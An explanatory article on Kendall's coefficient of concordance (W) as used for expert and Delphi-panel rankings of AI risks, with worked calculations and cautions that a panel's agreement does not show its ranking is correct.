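# Kendall's coefficient of concordance for expert ratings of AI risk, and why agreement does not show that the ratings are correct

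## Expert rankings of AI risks, and the difference between agreement and correctness

Kendall's coefficient of concordance, usually written W, measures how similarly several people rank the same items, on a scale from 0 to 1. W is 1 when everyone gives the same ranking and 0 when the rankings cancel out, leaving every item with the same average rank. The coefficient dates from 1939 and suits any panel that ranks a common list, such as wine tasters or sports judges.

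Panels of experts now rank the risks of artificial intelligence, the safety practices that might reduce them, and the companies that build AI systems. Kendall's W measures how closely the members of a panel agree, so a high W does not by itself show that their ranking is correct, although readers often conclude that it is.

### Why researchers ask experts

Peter Slattery and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found 1,725 AI risks in 74 published frameworks, and most of them fitted into 24 categories. No government or company can put equal effort into all of these risks. ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to weigh each possible harm by its likelihood and to put the most effort into those that rank highest.

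Insurers can estimate the likelihood of an ordinary hazard, such as a house fire, from records of past cases. Some AI risks, such as deepfake fraud and cybercrime, also happen often enough to count. But there is no such record for other risks, such as a highly capable AI system causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals its makers never intended. A list of priorities still has to place both kinds on a single scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts on the 24 categories, gives roughly this reason for asking experts, noting that data on many of the risks are scarce and that the field is changing fast.

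The shortage of records has a second consequence. It leaves nobody with an easy way to check what the experts answer.

### Ranks and pooled rankings

A *rater* is the person, or sometimes the computer program, that does the judging. An *item* is one of the things being judged, such as an AI risk, a safety practice or an AI company. Raters rank the items by putting them in order of some characteristic, and an item's *rank* is its place in that order, with 1 at the top. All the raters must use the same characteristic. An expert who orders risks by how many people they could kill is answering a different question from one who orders them by how soon they might occur. *Species Associations* (Legendre, 2005), an article about using W in ecology, therefore restricts the coefficient to judgements of the same general property of the items.

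Ranks don't show how far apart items are. *The Statistical Analysis of Ranked Data* (Rider, 1952), a guide written for the US Air Force, gives the example of four men ranked by height. The gaps between neighbours are two inches, one inch and four inches, but each man is one rank from the next. Similarly, the top risk in a ranking of AI risks might be ten times as serious as the second or only slightly more serious, and the ranks would be the same.

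People can often rank things they could not measure, such as Rider's examples of the personality of individuals and the beauty of manufactured articles. Ranks also prevent one or two huge numbers from dominating a calculation. For these reasons, analysts sometimes convert scores into ranks even when the raters gave scores, say from 1 to 5. Items with equal scores then each receive the average of the places they occupy, so two items tied for fourth and fifth place are both ranked 4.5.

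A *pooled ranking* orders items by the sum or average of the raters' ranks, which both give the same order. In another of Rider's examples, three judges rank five objects, a to e. The ranks add up to 8 for a, 9 for b, 5 for c, 10 for d and 13 for e. Sorted from smallest total to largest, the pooled order is c, a, b, d, e. None of the judges gave that order, and only one put c first. Rider notes that sorting by totals produces the best estimate in a least-squares sense, which here means that no other order is closer, in squared differences, to the judges' ranks. The pooled order can be the closest fit to the judges' ranks even if the judges are wrong.

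Adding up ranks also produces a pooled ranking for any panel, even one whose members disagree about nearly everything. A reader who sees only that ranking cannot tell whether the panel was nearly unanimous or deeply divided. This is the practical reason for publishing a measure of agreement alongside it.

### How a Delphi study runs

Many expert rankings come from a *Delphi study*, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which experts see the panel's answers and may revise their own. Norman Dalkey developed the method in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, for a project sponsored by the US military. The experts had to imagine they were Soviet planners and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount, another question without a track record.

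Skulmoski, Hartman and Krahn (2007), in *The Delphi Method for Graduate Research*, say the classical Delphi method has four features. The experts are anonymous to one another, so that nobody defers to a famous expert. They answer more than once, and between rounds the organisers tell them what the others thought. At the end, the organisers combine the answers statistically.

Three rounds are typical. When the aim is a ranking, the experts often brainstorm items in the first round. The organisers then shorten the list, and the experts rank or rate what remains. Before the next round, each expert receives a summary of the panel's answers, such as the median and the spread, often with the reasons people gave, and can then keep or change their own answers. Saeri and colleagues, whose panel started from a ready-made list of risks, expect this exchange to help experts resolve differences that arose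 only from reading a definition differently, and to reveal substantive disagreements.

The organisers of a Delphi study end it when they consider their question answered, either because the panel has exchanged enough information or because it has reached consensus. To judge consensus, they can set a *consensus threshold*, a rule for when answers count as agreed. If they keep running rounds until the panel meets the threshold, agreement in the final round partly reflects the stopping rule and is not purely a finding about the panel.

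The choice of panel matters at least as much as the rounds. Organisers select people for their expertise rather than to represent the general population, and they often find further members by asking the first ones to recommend colleagues. Skulmoski and colleagues list four requirements for an expert: knowledge of and experience with the issue, willingness to take part, enough time, and the ability to communicate. The list does not include a record of correct past judgements, and no such record could exist for many of the questions that people bring to a Delphi panel.

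### Where W came from

The statistician Maurice Kendall and the psychologist Bernard Babington Smith introduced W in 1939 in *The Problem of m Rankings*, where m is the number of rankings. Statisticians could already compare two rankings of the same objects, but Kendall and Babington Smith wanted a single measure of agreement among any number of rankings.

The Air Force statisticians for whom Rider wrote were advising on photographic film, reconnaissance binoculars, coffee tasting and the findings of officers' promotion boards, all of which produced ranked data. Ecologists later broadened the idea of a judge. In Legendre's article, the "judges" are species of mites and the objects are patches of peat, ranked for each species by its abundance there.

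Delphi researchers took up this kind of statistics later. In information systems, they had used the Delphi method for years to rank the key issues facing managers. Schmidt (1997) criticized that work for lacking a definitive procedure and statistical support for its conclusions. Schmidt proposed a method for ranking-type Delphi surveys that used nonparametric statistics, which do not require scores to follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. W is one of these statistics, and it has since become a common way for such studies to report how far a panel agrees. Rankings of risks were among the early applications. In 2001, Schmidt and three co-authors published a ranking of the risks in software projects, drawn from panels in Finland, Hong Kong and the United States.

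### Reliability, validity and a criterion

Suppose several bathroom scales of the same make all read two kilograms heavy. A person who weighs 70 kilograms will get the same wrong reading, 72 kilograms, on every one.

*Reliability* is how closely repeated or parallel measurements agree, and *validity* is how closely measurements match the thing they are meant to measure. These scales are highly reliable but less valid, because their readings are off by two kilograms. Putting a certified 20-kilogram weight on any one of them would reveal the error, whereas buying a sixth scale from the same factory would not. The weight is a *criterion*, a standard from outside the set of instruments being tested. For a panel of raters, a criterion is something other than the panel's opinions, such as a count of what later happened.

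Because the scales add the same two kilograms to everybody, they still rank the family correctly by weight. An error can change a ranking only if it affects some items more than others. Suppose this make of scale read two kilograms heavy only for people under 60 kilograms. Someone who weighs 59 kilograms would then show as 61 and appear heavier than someone who weighs 60, and every scale in the house would give the same wrong order. Similarly, experts who overstate all AI risks equally would still rank them correctly, but experts who share a tendency to overstate one kind of risk could agree unanimously on a wrong order.

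Tinsley and Weiss (1975), in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, distinguish agreement among raters from reliability among raters, because raters can have one without the other. If one expert scores three risks 5, 4 and 3, and another scores them 3, 2 and 1, their scores differ on every risk, but they put the risks in the same order. The only kind of agreement that W measures is *concordance*, which means similarity of order, whatever the level of the scores.

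### Three claims that reports run together

A sentence such as "experts agree on the most serious AI risks" can contain three different claims: that the experts agree, that they agree more than they would by chance, and that their ranking is correct.

A few words can be all that separates a claim about what experts believe from a claim about the world. *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham's article for MIT's business school about the 2026 survey, would have a headline about the risks themselves without its last four words. In the article, Slattery, who co-wrote the survey, says that the results show what experts think deserves attention now and do not foretell what will happen. The survey itself contains both kinds of claim. Saeri and colleagues warn in a note that their probabilities "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies",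 but their executive summary refers simply to "the highest-severity risks".

The claim that the experts agree describes the answers they gave. Anyone with the full set of rankings can check it, and it is true of that panel and that list of risks regardless of why they agree.

A significance test of agreement compares the experts with an imaginary panel whose members rank independently of one another. It gives the probability that such a panel would agree at least as much as the real one did. Chance agreement is more likely when the list is short. Four items have 24 possible orders, so two people who order them at random will match perfectly about once in 24 attempts. In Legendre's formulation, the null hypothesis is that the judges produced their rankings independently. Rejecting it shows that at least some of the judges' rankings go together, but not why. The judges may have perceived the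 same facts or read the same book. In the last round of a Delphi study, the raters have also seen one another's answers, so their rankings are already known not to be strictly independent.

Judging whether a ranking is correct means comparing it with a criterion. Rider distinguishes this from agreement using four objects of the same size and shape but different weights. When one person ranks them by weight, the experimenter, who knows the true order, can count how many pairs the person put in the right order. Rider calls this measuring the ability to rank correctly. When two people rank the objects, Rider measures their agreement with the same count, using either person's ranking in place of the true order. The calculation is the same, but a perfect score now means only that the two people gave the same ranking.

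W extends the comparison between people to a whole panel. It uses only the ranks that the raters gave, without reference to a true order. It therefore measures how much the experts agree, and a significance test can assess whether they agree more than expected by chance, but neither directly measures whether they are right. Agreement may still be indirect evidence that they are right, and how strong that evidence is depends on why they agree.

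## How Kendall's W is defined and calculated

Kendall's W compares the spread of the risks' rank sums with the widest spread that a panel of that size could produce. The more the experts agree, the more the rank sums spread out. If every expert puts the same risk first, that risk receives only 1s and has a small sum, while the risk that everyone puts last has a large one. If the experts disagree, each risk receives a mixture of high and low ranks, and the sums are close together.

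### Five raters and six risks

Suppose that five experts rank six AI risks, A to F, giving rank 1 to the most serious.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Rater 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Rater 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Rater 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Rater 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| **Rank sum** | 7 | 9 | 15 | 21 | 24 | 29 |
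| Deviation from the mean sum | −10.5 | −8.5 | −2.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 11.5 |
| Squared deviation | 110.25 | 72.25 | 6.25 | 12.25 | 42.25 | 132.25 |

The number of raters is m and the number of items is n, so here m = 5 and n = 6. Each rater assigns the ranks 1 to 6, which add up to 21, so the five raters' ranks add up to 105. Dividing this total by the six risks gives a mean rank sum of 17.5. For any panel, the mean rank sum is m(n + 1)/2.

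The deviations from the mean always add up to zero, so we square them before adding them. The sum of the squared deviations is S, which is 375.5 in this example.

On its own S is hard to interpret, because it grows with the number of raters and the number of items. It needs a maximum to stand against. If all five experts gave the same ranking, the rank sums would be 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 in some order, and the squared deviations from 17.5 would add up to 437.5. In general, perfect agreement produces the sums m, 2m, 3m and so on up to nm, and S then equals m²(n³ − n)/12. No set of complete rankings can exceed this. Dividing S by its maximum gives the coefficient:

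W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

For the five experts, W = (12 × 375.5) / (25 × 210) = 4,506 / 5,250 = 0.858.

Textbooks also print a second version of the formula, and Legendre gives both. The second version uses the squares of the rank sums, without calculating the deviations. If Q is the total of those squares, then W = (12Q − 3m²n(n + 1)²) / (m²(n³ − n)). Here Q is 2,213, and W is again 0.858.

Adding up each rater's ranks is a way to check the data before repeating the calculation. Real Statistics, a website that teaches statistics with spreadsheets, does this in an example where seven judges rank eight films and each judge's ranks should total 36. This reveals a mistyped or missing rank, but not a rater who has read the scale backwards. If rater 5 had taken 6 to mean the most serious risk and written 5, 6, 4, 2, 3, 1, the ranks would still total 21, but W for the panel would fall from 0.86 to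 0.33. When one ranking runs against all the others, it is worth asking that expert what the numbers meant before reporting a disagreement.

The lowest possible value of W is 0, which occurs when all the rank sums are equal. Some panels cannot reach it. With five raters and six items, for example, the mean rank sum is 17.5. A sum of whole ranks differs from that mean by at least 0.5, so W cannot fall below about 0.003.

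### The mean correlation between pairs of raters

Another way to measure agreement in a panel is to compare its members two at a time. The *Spearman correlation* measures the similarity of two rankings, from −1 when one is the reverse of the other to 1 when they are identical. It equals 1 − 6D/(n³ − n), where n is the number of items and D is the sum of the squared differences between each item's two ranks.

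Raters 2 and 3, the least similar pair in the panel, differ by one place on four of the risks and by two places on B and E. Their squared differences add up to 12, so their correlation is 1 − 72/210, or 0.66. The most similar pair, raters 1 and 4, differ only in the order of C and D, and their correlation is 0.94. The five raters form ten pairs, with a mean correlation of 0.82.

There is no need to work out all ten. Kendall and Gibbons's *Rank Correlation Methods* (1990), the latest edition of a textbook that Kendall first published in 1948, gives the mean directly from W:

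mean Spearman correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

With m = 5 and W = 0.858, the mean correlation r is 3.29/4, or 0.82. Rearranging the equation gives W = (1 + (m − 1)r)/m, so W and r carry the same information once the panel size m is known.

The equation is easier to understand if the correlations are laid out in a square grid, with one row and one column for each rater, because W is the average of all the cells. A panel of five has 25 cells. Twenty hold the correlations between different raters, with each pair appearing twice. The five on the diagonal hold each rater's correlation with himself or herself, which is always 1. The twenty correlations between different raters average 0.823, so the cells add up to 5 + (20 × 0.823) = 21.46, and W is 21.46/25 = 0.858.

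Kendall's W can be confused with Kendall's tau, a coefficient for two rankings. Tau is the number of pairs of items that two raters put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. For two people who rank five objects, Rider calculates a tau of 0.4 and a Spearman's coefficient of 0.6. Rider generally prefers tau, but the equation above relates W to Spearman's coefficient, so putting an average tau into it gives a wrong answer.

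### Why small panels look more concordant

The 1s on the diagonal don't measure agreement between experts, and in a small panel they make up a large part of the grid. If every expert ranks the items at random, some pairs will agree and others disagree by chance, and the expected correlation between two experts is 0. The diagonal still holds m ones among the m² cells, so the expected value of W is m/m², or 1/m.

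When two raters each rank the items at random, W averages 0.5. The average is 0.33 for three raters and 0.10 for ten. The number of items does not affect this average, but it does affect how widely W varies around it, which matters for significance tests.

The same effect raises W when there is some real similarity between the raters:

| Raters | W expected from random rankings | W if the mean Spearman correlation is 0.3 | W if the mean Spearman correlation is 0.6 |
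|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.60 |

A W of about 0.65 could come from two people whose rankings are only loosely alike or from ten people whose rankings are much closer. Comparing the W of a three-person panel with that of a thirty-person panel is therefore misleading, but their mean correlations can be compared. Real Statistics advises readers who ask how to interpret a value of W to convert it into the mean correlation first.

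Rider's example of three judges ranking five objects shows how large the effect can be. The rank sums give S = 34 out of a maximum of 90, so W = 0.38. The correlations between pairs of judges are 0.4, 0.1 and −0.3, with a mean of 0.07, so the judges barely agree, though the value of W might suggest modest agreement. Three judges ranking at random would have an average W of 0.33, so almost all of the 0.38 comes from the small size of the panel.

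Independent rankings by m raters have an average W of 1/m. W is exactly 0 only when the rankings offset one another so that every item has the same rank sum. Descriptions of W nevertheless often equate 0 with random ranking. *Decision concordance with incomplete expert rankings in manufacturing applications* (Franceschini and Maisano, 2020), for instance, describes it as "no agreement or independence of rankings". The difference hardly matters in a panel of a hundred, where independent rankings have an average W of 0.01, but it does matter in a panel of three, where the average is about 0.33.

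Subtracting the baseline, 1/m, from W corrects it for chance. Dividing the result by 1 − 1/m keeps the score for perfect agreement at 1 and gives (mW − 1)/(m − 1), which is the mean Spearman correlation again.

With two raters, W is (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation between their rankings. If r is 0, W is 0.5. W is 0 only if r is −1, meaning that one rater exactly reverses the other's order. For example, if one expert ranks six risks 1 to 6 and a second ranks them 6 to 1, every risk has a rank sum of 7, so S and W are both 0.

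In larger panels, W can be 0 with much milder disagreement. As Rider points out, if two people disagree completely, a third cannot disagree completely with both. Three raters could rank three items as 1, 2, 3, then 2, 3, 1, then 3, 1, 2. Every item's ranks add up to 6, so W is 0, though each pair of raters has a correlation of only −0.5. The lowest possible mean correlation between pairs of m raters is −1/(m − 1), which is −0.5 for three raters, −0.25 for five and about −0.01 for a hundred.

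### Rankings as arrows

W also has a geometric interpretation, which makes several of these results easier to see. *Correlation Analysis of Paired Ranking Data*, a textbook chapter, treats a ranking of t objects as a point in t-dimensional space, with each object's rank as one coordinate. The arithmetic is the same in six dimensions as in two.

Rater 1's ranks are 1 to 6. Subtracting the average rank, 3.5, centres them at zero and gives −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. These six numbers are the coordinates of an arrow that starts at the origin. By Pythagoras's theorem, the square of the arrow's length is the sum of the squared coordinates, 17.5, so the arrow is about 4.18 units long. Dividing every coordinate by 4.18 scales the arrow to length 1 without changing its direction. Each of the five raters can be represented this way by an arrow of length 1, whose direction represents that rater's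 ranking.

Two arrows that point the same way belong to raters with identical rankings. If the arrows are at right angles, the Spearman correlation is 0, and if they point in opposite directions, it is −1. (In general, the correlation is the cosine of the angle between them.)

W is the squared length of the average of the five arrows, taken coordinate by coordinate. If the arrows all point the same way, their average also has length 1. If they point in different directions, they partly cancel, and the average is shorter. The coordinates of the average arrow are the deviations of the rank sums (−10.5, −8.5 and so on), each divided by 5 × 4.18. The squared deviations add up to S, so the squared length is 375.5/(25 × 17.5) = 375.5/437.5 = 0.858, as before.

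The direction of the average arrow gives the pooled ranking. Sorting the arrow's coordinates from lowest to highest gives A, B, C, D, E, F, which is the order of the rank sums and also happens to be rater 1's order. The arrow's length shows how far the raters shared the pooled ranking. A panel usually publishes both the ranking and the level of agreement.

The baseline of 1/m also has a geometric explanation. Adding m arrows of length 1 that point in random directions is like taking m random steps, which rarely lead exactly back to the start. The squared distance from the start is m on average. Averaging the arrows instead of adding them divides the distance by m and the squared distance by m², which leaves 1/m.

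The square root of W, 0.93 in the example, is the average correlation between each rater's ranks and the panel's rank sums. No ranking, not even the true one, can have a higher average correlation with the raters' ranks than the rank sums do.

### Ties

Experts who score risks from 1 to 5 often give several risks the same score. The analyst ranks each rater's scores separately and gives tied risks the average of the ranks they would otherwise fill. This doesn't change the sum of the rater's ranks or the mean rank sum, but it reduces the spread of the ranks. For example, risks in fourth and fifth place have squared ranks of 16 and 25, which add up to 41. If they tie, each has rank 4.5, and the squares add up to 40.5. A group of t tied risks lowers the sum of squares by (t³ − t)/12, which is 0.5 for two risks, 2 for three and 10 for five.

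A panel whose rankings contain ties therefore cannot reach the maximum in the ordinary formula, even if its members agree about everything. Kendall (1945), in *The treatment of ties in ranking problems*, devoted a whole article to methods for this situation. The usual correction works out t³ − t for every group of ties in every rater's ranking, adds the results together to get T, and lowers the denominator accordingly:

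W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n) − mT)

Suppose rater 1 had tied A and B, giving each a rank of 1.5. The rank sums of A and B would then be 7.5 and 8.5, and S would fall slightly to 374. With one tied pair, T = 2³ − 2 = 6. The ordinary formula gives W = 0.855, and the formula corrected for ties gives W = 0.860.

The correction often makes little difference. In Real Statistics's example of judges and films, six of the seven judges have at least one tie and T is 60, yet the correction only raises W from 0.635 to about 0.646. The correction matters much more when raters score a long list of items on a short scale and use only part of it. If every expert on a panel scores 24 risks from 1 to 5 and gives the same twelve risks a 5, the same ten a 4 and the same two a 3, the ordinary formula gives a W of only 0.80, while the corrected formula gives 1. Experts on AI risk may well bunch their scores near the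 top of a severity scale, so a report based on such scores should state whether its W includes the correction.

An expert who gives every risk the same score has not ranked the risks at all, so their centred ranks are all zero. This expert still counts as a rater after the correction for ties. If four experts rank the risks identically and a fifth gives them all a 5, the corrected W is 0.8, but it would be 1 without the fifth expert. It seems cleaner to leave such a rater out of the calculation and report the omission.

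Ties can also make the equation linking W to the mean Spearman correlation slightly inexact. In Legendre's example, the raters are four species of mite and the items are ten sites, and two of the species have ties. The corrected W is 0.442. The mean of the six Spearman correlations is 0.253, which the equation converts to 0.440. The two values of W differ because the corrected formula gives less weight to rankings with many ties, while the mean correlation weights all pairs of raters equally. The values are equal when every rater has the same pattern of ties.

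### Raters who rank only some of the items

The formula assumes that every rater ranks every item. Experts given a long list of AI risks may not want to rank them all, and a cybersecurity expert may have no view on, say, the environmental harm of data centres. Franceschini and Maisano add that people tend to concentrate on the extremes of a list and judge those items more reliably than the ones in the middle, so a partial ranking isn't necessarily careless.

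The simplest way to handle missing ratings is to drop raters or items until the data are complete. A researcher running a Delphi study wrote to Real Statistics about a panel of nine judges and eleven items, in which only six judges had rated everything. The site recommended using only those six judges or dropping some of the items. Both options can distort the result. Dropping raters leaves only those who were willing to judge everything, and they may not be the ones who know most about each item. Dropping items removes the ones that experts found hardest to judge, on which they might have disagreed most.

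Organisers who expect gaps in the rankings can plan them in advance. James Durbin extended W in 1951 to panels in which each rater ranks the same number of items, each item is ranked by the same number of raters, and each pair of items is compared by the same number of raters. For example, seven experts could cover seven risks by ranking only three each. Every risk would then receive three ranks, and exactly one expert would compare each pair of risks. If all the experts had the same underlying order in mind, the rank sums would be 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, which gives the maximum S. The design cuts each expert's work by more than half, but it does not help when experts choose which risks to skip.

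Franceschini and Maisano try to handle that less orderly case. In their approach, experts may name only the items at the top or bottom of the list, with or without ordering them, and may exclude items they do not know. Each item then receives a *midrank*, the average of the places it might occupy, and the analyst calculates W from the midranks. If an expert names two of five items as the most important without ordering them, those two share first and second place and have a midrank of 1.5. The other three share third to fifth place and have a midrank of 4.

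Excluded items are harder to handle. An item that an expert left out for lack of knowledge might belong anywhere, even above the expert's first choice, so the ranks of the other items become uncertain too. How to fill a gap therefore depends on why the expert left it. Real Statistics makes a similar point with the example of a rater who skipped an item out of intense dislike, where it is reasonable to assign the lowest rank. That rank would have no basis if an expert skipped a risk because it was unfamiliar.

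Giving unranked items a shared rank can also change what W measures. Suppose that each expert on a panel names the three most serious of 24 risks, and that all of them name the same three in the same order. The other 21 risks share places 4 to 24, so each receives a rank of 14 from every expert. W is then 1 with the correction for ties and 0.33 without it. A W of 1 looks like complete agreement about all 24 risks, although no expert ordered 21 of them. Without the correction, the experts' identical answers look like weak agreement.

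## What a value of W does and does not say about agreement

Even random rankings usually produce a W above 0, so researchers test whether a panel's W is higher than chance would plausibly give. A W that passes this test can still be very small. Many researchers then describe the agreement as "moderate" or "strong", but the label depends on whose scale they picked. W also reflects only the order of the items. Experts who rank the risks identically, giving a W of 1, may still disagree about how likely those risks are. W can also be 0 when the whole panel agrees that every item on its list matters.

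### Testing W against random rankings

A significance test of W gives a *p-value*, the probability that independent raters would produce a W at least as high as the one observed. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

The usual test converts W into a statistic called chi-squared:

chi-squared = m(n − 1)W

If the raters ranked at random, this statistic would roughly follow a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For the panel of five experts and six risks, W is 0.858, so chi-squared is 5 × 5 × 0.858 = 21.5 with 5 degrees of freedom, and p is about 0.0007.

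The chi-squared curve is a poor approximation for such a small panel. If all five experts had given the same ranking, chi-squared would be 25 and p would be about 1 in 7,000. But six risks can be ranked in 720 orders, so the exact chance that four experts ranking independently and at random would all match the first is 1 in 720⁴, or about 1 in 270 billion.

Kendall and Babington Smith proposed a more accurate test in 1939. It compares the statistic F = (m − 1)W/(1 − W) with an F distribution with n − 1 − 2/m and (m − 1)(n − 1 − 2/m) degrees of freedom. For the five experts, F is 24.2 and p is about 2 in ten million.

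A permutation test gives a p-value for W without relying on a theoretical distribution. A computer shuffles each rater's ranks separately, calculates W for the shuffled rankings and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the proportion of W values, including the observed one, that are at least as high as the observed W.

Legendre simulated panels of 2 to 30 independent raters who ranked 5 to 100 items, running each combination 10,000 times. An accurate test at the 0.05 level should wrongly find agreement in 5% of these runs. The permutation test did so, but the chi-squared test did so too rarely whenever the panel had fewer than 20 raters, however many items they ranked. The chi-squared test was also more likely than the permutation test to miss agreement that Legendre had built into the rankings. Marozzi (2014), in *Testing for concordance between several criteria*, extended the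 simulations to the F test. It performed similarly to the permutation test, and Marozzi recommends it because it is much easier to compute.

On a small panel, the choice of test can determine whether W is statistically significant. For Legendre's four mite species, W is 0.442, which is significant at the 0.05 level under the permutation test (p = 0.045) but not under the chi-squared test (p of about 0.07). Many Delphi panels have fewer than 20 members, so they face the same problem. The chi-squared test is conservative, so its error is to miss agreement.

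### Significance is a low bar

A larger panel can reach significance with a smaller W. Suppose that 272 experts, the number in the MIT survey, each ranked 24 risks and that W was only 0.02. Chi-squared would be 272 × 23 × 0.02, or about 125, with 23 degrees of freedom. Anything above about 35 is significant, so even a W of 0.006 would be enough, and here p is far below one in a billion. Yet the mean Spearman correlation between two experts would be 0.016, so knowing one expert's ranking would be almost no help in guessing another's.

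Some Delphi studies nevertheless report the p-value as if it measured agreement. *Developing a competency framework for operating room nurse specialist training instructors* gives W as 0.157 in one round and 0.112 in the next, and describes both as a statistically significant level of agreement. W fell by more than a quarter between the rounds, but chi-squared fell only from 138.7 to 133.8, because m(n − 1) had grown. *Development of health emergency response capability evaluation framework for primary health institutions* calls the coordination among experts satisfactory, with W between 0.16 and 0.20 and p below 0.001. Both studies contradict the claim in *A Delphi method on the positive impact of COVID-19* that a low W automatically comes with a p-value above 0.05.

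The same confusion occurs with other measures and in recent AI research. *Do they agree?* (2015), a critique of Italy's national research assessment, faults the agency for reading a statistically significant kappa (a measure of how often two raters choose the same category) as agreement. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) compares five evaluators' rankings of about 90 texts written to rebut a claim. In eight of nine conditions, W exceeded a permutation baseline, which the paper takes as proof of "genuine agreement". The test makes unrelated rankings an unlikely explanation, but it does not show whether the agreement is strong or weak.

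A test of W is perhaps most useful when the result is not significant. *Proposition of a Method to Measure Rankings Using the Delphi Technique* (Chaves, Mazzon and Souza, 2012) describes a panel of eleven experts who ranked ten benefits of cloud computing. In their first ranking round, W was 0.144 with a p-value of 0.1. If all eleven had ranked at random, their pooled ranking would have had at least this much agreement behind it about one time in ten.

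### What "moderate" and "strong" rest on

In a 1997 article on ranking-type Delphi surveys, Schmidt described a W of 0.1 as very weak agreement, 0.3 as weak, 0.5 as moderate, 0.7 as strong and 0.9 as unusually strong. Researchers in many fields have used this scale, for example in *Identification of Behavior Change Techniques and Engagement Strategies*, a study of features for an app to reduce drinking.

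The labels are rules of thumb. Nothing in the formula for W makes 0.5 or 0.7 a boundary. Later studies generally cite someone for their cut-offs, but not always the same person. *An Intervention to Promote Medication Understanding and Use Self-Efficacy*, for instance, credits Kendall with the rule that 0.7 or more is strong agreement.

Schmidt labels a W of 0.3 weak and a W of 0.5 moderate, but Chaves and colleagues reprint Schmidt's five points as ranges, in which any value above 0.3 and up to 0.5 is moderate. When members of their cloud computing panel saw the group's ranking and could revise their own, W rose to 0.389. The researchers called this moderate and ended the study. On Schmidt's scale, 0.389 is slightly closer to weak than to moderate, and the mean correlation between pairs of panel members was 0.33.

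Other authors start from different cut-offs. *Development of a nutritional management protocol*, a Delphi study on patients with brain injuries, puts the boundaries at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. effectsize's *Interpret Kendall's Coefficient of Concordance W*, the manual page for a function in the statistical language R, borrows a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977 for kappa. *A Digital Game Maturity Model (DGMM)* (2017) borrows another kappa scale. The results for the same four values of W are as follows:

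| Scale | W = 0.25 | W = 0.40 | W = 0.65 | W = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt | very weak to weak | weak to moderate | moderate to strong | strong to unusually strong |
| Chaves and colleagues | low | moderate | high | very high |
| *Development of a nutritional management protocol* | weak | moderate | good | strong |
| effectsize | fair | moderate | substantial | almost perfect |
| *A Digital Game Maturity Model (DGMM)* | poor | poor | substantial | excellent |

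Scales made for kappa are a bad fit for W. Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict, but two people who rank at random have an average W of 0.5, which the R function would label moderate agreement. The kappa scales also differ from one another. *Do they agree?* compares guidelines that variously label a kappa of 0.65 "substantial", "good" or "questionable".

Any fixed cut-off for W also requires a higher mean correlation in a large panel than in a small one. To reach 0.7, a common threshold for ending a Delphi study, a panel of thirty needs a mean correlation of 0.69, but a panel of two needs only 0.40. A cut-off for the mean correlation would at least apply the same standard to every panel.

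W treats every part of the list alike, but people who use a ranking to set priorities care mostly about the top. If a large panel agrees unanimously on the order of the top three of 24 risks but ranks the rest at random, W is only about 0.33, or "weak" on Schmidt's scale, even though those three risks are the most likely to receive money.

### The same order at different levels

Suppose that three experts estimate the probability that each of four AI risks will lead to a catastrophe this century:

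| | Risk A | Risk B | Risk C | Risk D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Expert 2 | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Expert 3 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.02% |

All three experts put the risks in the same order, so W is 1. But expert 1 considers every risk a hundred times as likely as expert 3 does. Expert 1 gives D, the least likely risk, ten times the probability that expert 3 gives A, the most likely. The two could agree on which risk to tackle first and still disagree about whether any of the four deserves a large budget.

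Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, calls such agreement *consistency*, since each rater applies their own standard steadily, and reserves *consensus* for raters who give the same scores. Consistency is sometimes enough. If one examiner always marks essays two points lower than another, Stemler notes, adding two points to the stricter examiner's marks makes them comparable. But if the thing being judged has an objective meaning, as a probability does, the raters may need to agree on the scores themselves. The two experts' figures would match if we either multiplied expert 3's by 100 or divided expert 1's by 100, and the ranks give no reason to prefer either correction.

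Conversely, W can be 0 when experts approve of everything. Suppose five experts score five safety practices from 1 (useless) to 5 (essential). Each expert gives one practice a 4 and the rest a 5, and no two experts give the 4 to the same practice. All 25 scores are 4 or 5, and every practice averages 4.8, but the rank sums are equal, so W is 0. The panel has no shared order of priority, but it strongly agrees that all five practices are worth having. A reader who saw only W would probably conclude that the experts were divided.

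A high W also doesn't show that experts approve of what they rated. *Using the DELPHI Method for Model for Role Assignment* (2021) reports a W of 0.688 (p < 0.001) for experts' scores of a method for assessing the competence of software workers, and concludes that the experts agree the method is valid. But W would be the same if every score were one point lower, so finding out whether the experts thought well of the method requires looking at the scores themselves.

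*Factors that favor or hinder the acquisition of a digital culture*, a Chilean study with 23 experts, shows how agreement on the order of items can differ from agreement on each item's rating. It judged consensus on each factor by the *interquartile range*, the width of the middle half of the answers. W was 0.51 among the factors that met the study's criterion for consensus and 0.42 among the eight that did not, so the experts ordered the disputed factors almost as consistently as the agreed ones.

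### Opposed camps

W is 0 when two raters rank the items in opposite orders. It is also 0 when a larger panel splits evenly between two opposite orders, even though each expert agrees perfectly with half of the panel.

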